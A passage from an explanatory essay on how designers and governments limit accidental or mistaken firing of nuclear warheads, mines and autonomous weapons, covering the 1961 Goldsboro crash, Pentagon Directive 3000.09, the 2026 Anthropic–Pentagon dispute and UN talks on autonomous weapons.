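- 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- 1 in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire.

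The accident limit is set on the assumption that an accident has already happened, so an air force cannot make up for a dangerous bomb with a good flying record.

Nobody can demonstrate such figures directly, since the 3 million or so clean trials needed to show a rate below 1 in a million would destroy many of the parts. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Designers therefore claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each of two safety subsystems and multiply:

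1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In normal conditions a third switch, also rated at 1 in 1,000, brings the figure to 1 in a billion.

This calculation has the same weakness as the one McDonnell Douglas made for two warning systems. If 1 per cent of one subsystem's failures also occurred in the other, both would fail in about 11 accidents in a million, 11 times the limit. Designers use two different mechanisms to reduce this overlap. Plummer and Greenwood concede that lack of space sometimes forces compromises, such as one weak link serving both strong links.

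The argument for safety therefore depends more on physics than on statistics. Engineers know the melting point of a capacitor's material far better than they know the probability of a particular crash. Donnell considers it impossible to "test-in" safety because no number of destructive tests could cover every accident. Engineers instead use tests and computer models to check that each part behaves as expected from its material, and a separately funded group reviews the design. The one-in-a-million figure is thus a judgement about independence, not a measurement. It is still better founded than the claim about warning systems, because the engineers built both locks and can take them apart.

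The accident record adds little support. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. With 95 per cent confidence, this rules out only a chance of detonation above about 9 per cent per accident. Many of the early bombs also lacked the capsules of fissile material needed for a nuclear detonation.

The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a mid-1970s review that could not establish how unsafe some existing weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials nevertheless decided that, since no weapon had detonated by accident, they could commission more studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The first weapon with the new safety design was the B61-5 bomb of 1977, according to Sandia National Laboratories, and by 1990 only about half the stockpile had it.

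### Goldsboro, 1961

Early on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after a fuel leak in its right wing. Five of the eight people aboard survived and reported that all the bomb switches had been set to "safe". Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each yielding nearly four megatons, fell from the aircraft. Investigators took the bombs apart, and *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) lists which parts had operated.

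| | Bomb 1 | Bomb 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Timer | Ran its full course | Stopped at impact, after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Showed "arm", but its contacts had not moved there |

Pins should have held the arming rods in place. A lanyard ran from the pins to the crew compartment so that the crew could remove the pins in flight, and it was pulled when the aircraft broke up. The Air Force was already modifying its bombs to remove the lanyards. Once the rods were out, Bomb 1 went through its normal sequence as it fell, and the investigators concluded that the arm/safe switch had prevented a detonation.

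Bomb 2 was not close to a nuclear explosion, but the impact had turned its arm/safe switch to "arm", at least on the outside. This was worrying because the same type of switch had just prevented a nuclear explosion in Bomb 1. People at the site first believed from the crater that Bomb 2's ordinary explosive had gone off, but investigators rejected this after digging up the parts. A 1987 Sandia review, quoted by Wellerstein (2013) in *The final switch*, still says that the explosive went off.

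Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in 1969 that one "low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the aircraft's break-up could credibly have armed the bomb. Robert McNamara told officials in 1963 that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. An internal Sandia film, also quoted by Wellerstein, mentions about 30 incidents in which this type of switch had operated by accident.

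Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, says the bombs were not close to exploding, because the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps and two people in different positions had to act to arm them. Maggelet also counts three safety switches between Bomb 1's batteries and its firing circuit, and argues that in the earlier incidents only the arm/safe switch moved and the firing circuit never charged. *Brush with Catastrophe?* takes a middle position. It says the bomb could not have fired while the cockpit switch was off, but that no other known accident came so close.

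Maggelet is probably right that more than one switch was still safe, because the 1961 report apparently lists a separate high-voltage switch in that position. But it also found all the contacts closed in another of Maggelet's three, the trajectory switch. And the 19 steps count what a crew has to do, when the break-up had already done part of the work. The rods, batteries, timer and pressure switch all operated because the bomb had fallen out of an aircraft, so together they amounted to one condition. Bomb 1's rule was close to

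DETONATE = bomb falls from aircraft AND switch is armed

Nobody has published an estimate of how likely the break-up was to arm the switch, because the number of flights behind those 30 incidents is unknown. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 would be a thousand times the limit set in 1968. The high-voltage switch might have added some protection, but only if the same fault could not have armed both switches. Jones therefore has the better case about the design, although the probability of a detonation is unknown.

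Two years before the North Carolina accident, a Sandia study had warned that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

### Always, never and by whom

A warhead, too, must always work when ordered and never otherwise, but each added safeguard makes a dud slightly more likely. When Sandia's engineers proposed flight sensors for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable.

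In a warhead, however, this tradeoff is worthwhile. Suppose each of two strong links fails to open on 1 in 1,000 proper orders. About one warhead in 500 would then be a dud, but if the links also meet their safety ratings, together they stop all but one in a million accidental firing signals. A commander can make up for a dud by assigning a second warhead to the target. The tradeoff is worse for a launch rule, because waiting for a second sensor can use up all the time available.

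Strong links prevent accidents, but they do not check who sent the signal. Permissive action links add that check. They are coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code released by higher command, so a thief or a disobedient crew cannot use it. Sandia National Laboratories' *History Highlights Fact Sheet* dates their introduction to 1960. The two-person rule is a procedure that forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or to carry out a critical step alone. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, cited this "Two-Man Policy" as one reason to consider the chance of an accidental detonation extremely remote.

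A lock protects a weapon only if its code is handled well. Blair claimed that SAC had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that they would not delay a launch, which would have given up the locks' protection. The Air Force has denied this.

### Mines that stop being mines

Mines are the oldest kind of autonomous weapon. Nobody approves a mine's firing when it happens, so its designers have to decide in advance when it should become unable to fire.

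The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control. Anchored contact mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Loss of control therefore had to disable the weapon, the opposite of fail-deadly. But states whose mines did not meet these rules only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, which left a large gap. In September 2022 a drifting mine in the Black Sea exploded against a Romanian minesweeper that was trying to dispose of it. If that mine had once been anchored, it had not become harmless when it broke loose.

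Amended Protocol II of 1996, part of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons, sets failure limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days.

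If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month and up to ten may still work after four months. The back-up may therefore fail in at most one in 100 of the mines that did not self-destruct. A shared fault can be harmless here, because a dead battery that prevents self-destruction may also leave the mine unable to fire. But people on the ground cannot tell which of the remaining mines still work, so they have to treat all of them as live.

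Field evidence is thin and not very reassuring. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol existed. Pentagon tests had suggested that almost none would fail, but GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had not self-destructed. This suggests that the tests underestimated how often the mines would fail in the field. It does not show that more than 10 per cent failed, which would have meant nearly 12,000 mines across the whole theatre. It also does not show how many could still explode, since some may never have armed and others may have had dead batteries.

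### Applying the same choices to a launch rule

**A trigger should require a positive signal and never act on silence.** This works well for the order to launch, because a coded message can be as hard to produce by accident as a unique signal. Perimeter does not meet this requirement, because it relies on a dead line. The principle is harder to apply to sensors, because designers of warning systems cannot choose what an enemy missile looks like in the way that warhead designers can choose a pattern that no fire will produce. A research rocket may look much the same as a missile. Designers can at least make sure that a broken sensor never counts as a sign of attack, as it could in Blair's account of NORAD. Requiring a positive order also means that the country needs deputies and command posts that will survive, because dead leaders cannot send one.

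If officials switch on a system like Perimeter in a crisis, their permission could lapse after 12 hours unless they renew it. They would then have to authorize it 60 times in a 30-day crisis, and it would not stay on just because they forgot to switch it off. But if an attack seems to have begun, a crew that has lost contact with its leaders might hurry to launch before its permission runs out, so the period has to be long enough for the crew to investigate why contact was lost.

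**Tests and alarms should have different formats.** NORAD made this change after the line-check failures of 1980. Simulated attacks should likewise be in a form that live computers cannot read as a warning, which would have prevented the false alarm of November 1979. But a test in a separate format cannot prove that a real alarm would get through, so engineers still need to test the live channel occasionally, and they should disconnect anything that could launch a weapon while they do.

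**The weapon should be able to stop without receiving a message.** If the link fails, an order to launch in an hour unless someone cancels it, like Winnefeld's delayed response, goes ahead, while an order to launch in an hour only if someone confirms it does not. If the link failed one time in 100, the first order would let one in 100 recognised mistakes go ahead, and the second would block one in 100 intended retaliations. In the earlier peacetime illustration, 99 of every 100 warnings were false, so requiring confirmation is much safer. The choice is harder once a war has begun and an enemy is trying to cut the links.

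### A valid order based on a false alarm

None of the devices in a warhead would prevent a nuclear war that began with a false alarm. If a president believed the alarm and ordered a launch, the codes would be genuine and two officers would carry out the order together. The missile would accelerate normally, the strong links would receive the right patterns, and the weak links would be intact. The 1968 limits would no longer apply, because they cover only the time before arming begins.

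Weaver thinks warhead designers could still help at an earlier stage. He suggests redesigning parts of command and control so that more of them fail safe, which would reduce false positives without making it harder to send and verify a genuine order. This could prevent alarms like those caused by a faulty chip in 1980, but it would help much less with alarms like the one over a Norwegian rocket in 1995, when the radar was working correctly.

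## What do current laws and policies require of weapons that fire on conditions?

Since 1968 the United States has limited the chance that an accident sets off a nuclear warhead to 1 in a million. No government has published a similar limit on the chance that a false alarm satisfies a launch rule. Most have promised only that a human will make the final decision. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons sets requirements for testing and for stopping an engagement, but it leaves officials to decide how many errors are acceptable.

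### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that in June 2026 President Trump issued memorandum NSPM-11, in which he ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force.

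The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. As Breaking Defense reported when the policy was released, it also does not ban any particular weapon.

The directive requires realistic testing of weapons, including against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does lack detailed procedures, but it explicitly requires rigorous testing of weapons that use AI. A bigger gap is that it gives no guidance on how many harmless objects a test should include. A Patriot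 battery tested mostly against missiles could score well and still be dangerous when many friendly aircraft are nearby.

The directive requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but not to eliminate the risk by never firing. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires misses every attack. Testing must be more demanding where a mistake would do more harm. The same reasoning underlies the earlier threshold, F / (F + M), but the directive contains no numbers, including values for F or M. Numbers may exist elsewhere, since the directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

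Its fail-safe rule for stopping requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. This would stop a drone that had strayed out of its area or run out of time, but it would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot battery fired at the wrong aircraft well within any sensible limit of time or distance.

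The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts from this approval weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision. Patriot and Aegis, the systems involved in the mistaken shootdowns, appear to qualify. Exempt weapons must still be tested, but the senior officials need not examine their firing conditions. The directive does not cover mines or systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not apply to early-warning computers.

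The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and pointed out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress.

Written requirements also depend on people to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Even so, the result is a poor sign, because the directive relies on monitoring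 to detect when a weapon's surroundings have changed enough to require new tests.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the reliability of autonomous weapons became the subject of a contract dispute. The Defense Department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

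Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote the same day that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

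The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

If both statements are taken at face value, neither side wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon in 2026, but they disagreed about who should be able to rule it out. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. But "lawful" is a weak limit here, since Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action. Official plans may also change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military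 Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 that foresees systems acting first while people monitor them and states that future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

Amodei's objection was about error rates, which the Pentagon did not address in its reply. However, he did not say what error rate would be low enough, so his statement provided no more of a standard than the directive's "acceptable levels".

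### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. The promises cover different parts of the chain from sensor to launch.

| Statement | What people must control | What it requires of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, Britain and France, 2022** | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Human involvement in the critical steps, which it does not list |
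| **Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024** | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing |
| **US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025** | The actions that carry out the president's decision | Nothing specific |
| **Russian nuclear doctrine, November 2024** | The decision, which belongs to the president | "Reliable" data on an attack, with no definition of reliable |

In a paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the broadest of the four commitments because it also covers the warning satellites and radars that inform those decisions. But a person who only forwards a computer's assessment might count as involved.

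At a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control. The statement was a diplomatic advance because China had not made this commitment jointly with the United States before, but it is not binding. It would allow the posture that Richter and Tom attribute to China, in which software combines sensor data and leaders use the result to decide what to do.

The American act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentions how weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. In the earlier notation, these protect O and the steps after it, but not S or R. The act is harder to reverse than a presidential policy because only Congress can repeal it. The Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, for example, came with a framework that barred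 agencies from using AI to remove people from critical nuclear steps. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced that memorandum.

Russia does not seem to have made an equivalent commitment about AI. Its doctrine is the only one of the four texts to specify sensor conditions. These include reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies, or that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones has taken off and crossed the border. Meeting a condition allows the president to consider nuclear use but does not compel a launch. But drones and aircraft cross borders far more often than ballistic missiles do, so the second condition creates many more chances for a false alarm.

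In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that called for human control and oversight. The vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding, and this one set no standard for how accurate a warning has to be.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the mine protocol. A group of government experts worked on a draft text from 2024 to 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

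The draft built on the experts' 2023 list of measures to limit the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, geographical area and scale of its operation. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a provision similar to one in the Pentagon's directive.

These limits can prevent mistakes even if nobody knows the weapon's error rate. In the earlier formula for mistaken shots, N × f × h, a limit on time or area reduces N, the number of harmless objects the weapon encounters. With no operator to reject false alarms, h is 1. Suppose a weapon encounters 200 harmless vehicles an hour and mistakes 1 in 10,000 for a target. Over 24 hours, it would make 0.48 mistaken attacks on average. If it switched itself off after an hour, the average would be 0.02. A limit on target types can also reduce f, the false-alarm rate, for example by allowing attacks only on tanks.

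The draft did less about f itself. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, noted that some participants at a meeting in early 2026 wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems. Such a ban would apply directly to a weapon's firing conditions, though states would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be.

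The number of states ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Before the Review Conference in November, campaigners also called for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued that states had to act because autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield in Ukraine.

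The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that seven, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any one of them could have blocked it because the CCW works by consensus. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

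The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu's optimism is only partly justified. States now have a mandate to write an instrument, which they lacked before, but the countries that opposed a binding one in November can oppose it again in 2028.

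### What does the human see?

Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and shows the president "attack, 99 per cent". The president has six minutes to decide, believes the figure and orders a launch, which two officers carry out. The launch would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, and probably the American act too, even if the figure came from a single faulty sensor or from a classifier trained on data in which half the examples were attacks.

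The air-defence shootdowns showed that a human check needs separate information and enough time. A useful rule would therefore specify what the screen shows, such as each sensor's separate result, any faulty equipment and the past rate of false alarms.

Directive 3000.09 contains the beginnings of such a rule. It requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, "transparent feedback on system status", and data sources that people can audit. A display that met these requirements should have warned the sailors on the USS Gettysburg that their IFF equipment was not working.

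But the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds, identifies and ranks the targets and an operator then selects one. Such a weapon needs no senior review, even if the operator sees only what the software presents. CSIS argues for treating this whole chain of software as a weapon system. That would be an improvement, because an error early in the chain can determine the target before the operator sees anything.

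### Could anyone verify a numerical limit?

Opponents of numerical limits on false alarms argue that nobody could check whether weapons meet them. A weapon's error rate depends on where it operates and what the enemy does, so a rate measured on a test range may not hold in war. Governments are also reluctant to show their software to rivals. Even if they did, a country could change the software after the inspectors left, as Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth pointed out in a 2022 report on AI and arms control.

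For nuclear warning, the objection is largely right. Even a modest limit would take decades to test, and by then engineers would have replaced the system several times. Governments could still adopt requirements that engineers can check by examining the design. For example, they could require that two kinds of sensor agree, that the two share no computer, and that a broken sensor never count as a sign of attack.

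The objection is weaker for air defences. Showing that a battery would misidentify fewer than 1 in 10,000 friendly aircraft takes about 30,000 independent trials without an error. Coalition aircraft flew more sorties than that over Iraq in 30 days. An army could run the battery with its launchers disconnected, record every aircraft it would have fired at, and compare the record with known flights. This would measure how often the battery makes the error that killed the Tornado's crew, and national officials could require the test without foreign inspection. The trials would not be fully independent, because similar aircraft would fly repeatedly, and they would not show how the battery responds to an enemy using decoys.

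The mine protocol also shows that states can agree on numerical limits for weapons that fire without human approval, although testing whether an old mine still works is easier than testing whether a program can tell a tank from a bus.

Checking another country's compliance is harder, but Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each country would keep a sealed record of every engagement, including the data shown to the operator, and investigators could open it after a suspected violation. The record could show whether the operator had seen enough to make a real decision, but it would not prove that the weapon's error rate was low. Such a check is useful for an air-defence battery, which will fire again, but of little use after a nuclear launch.
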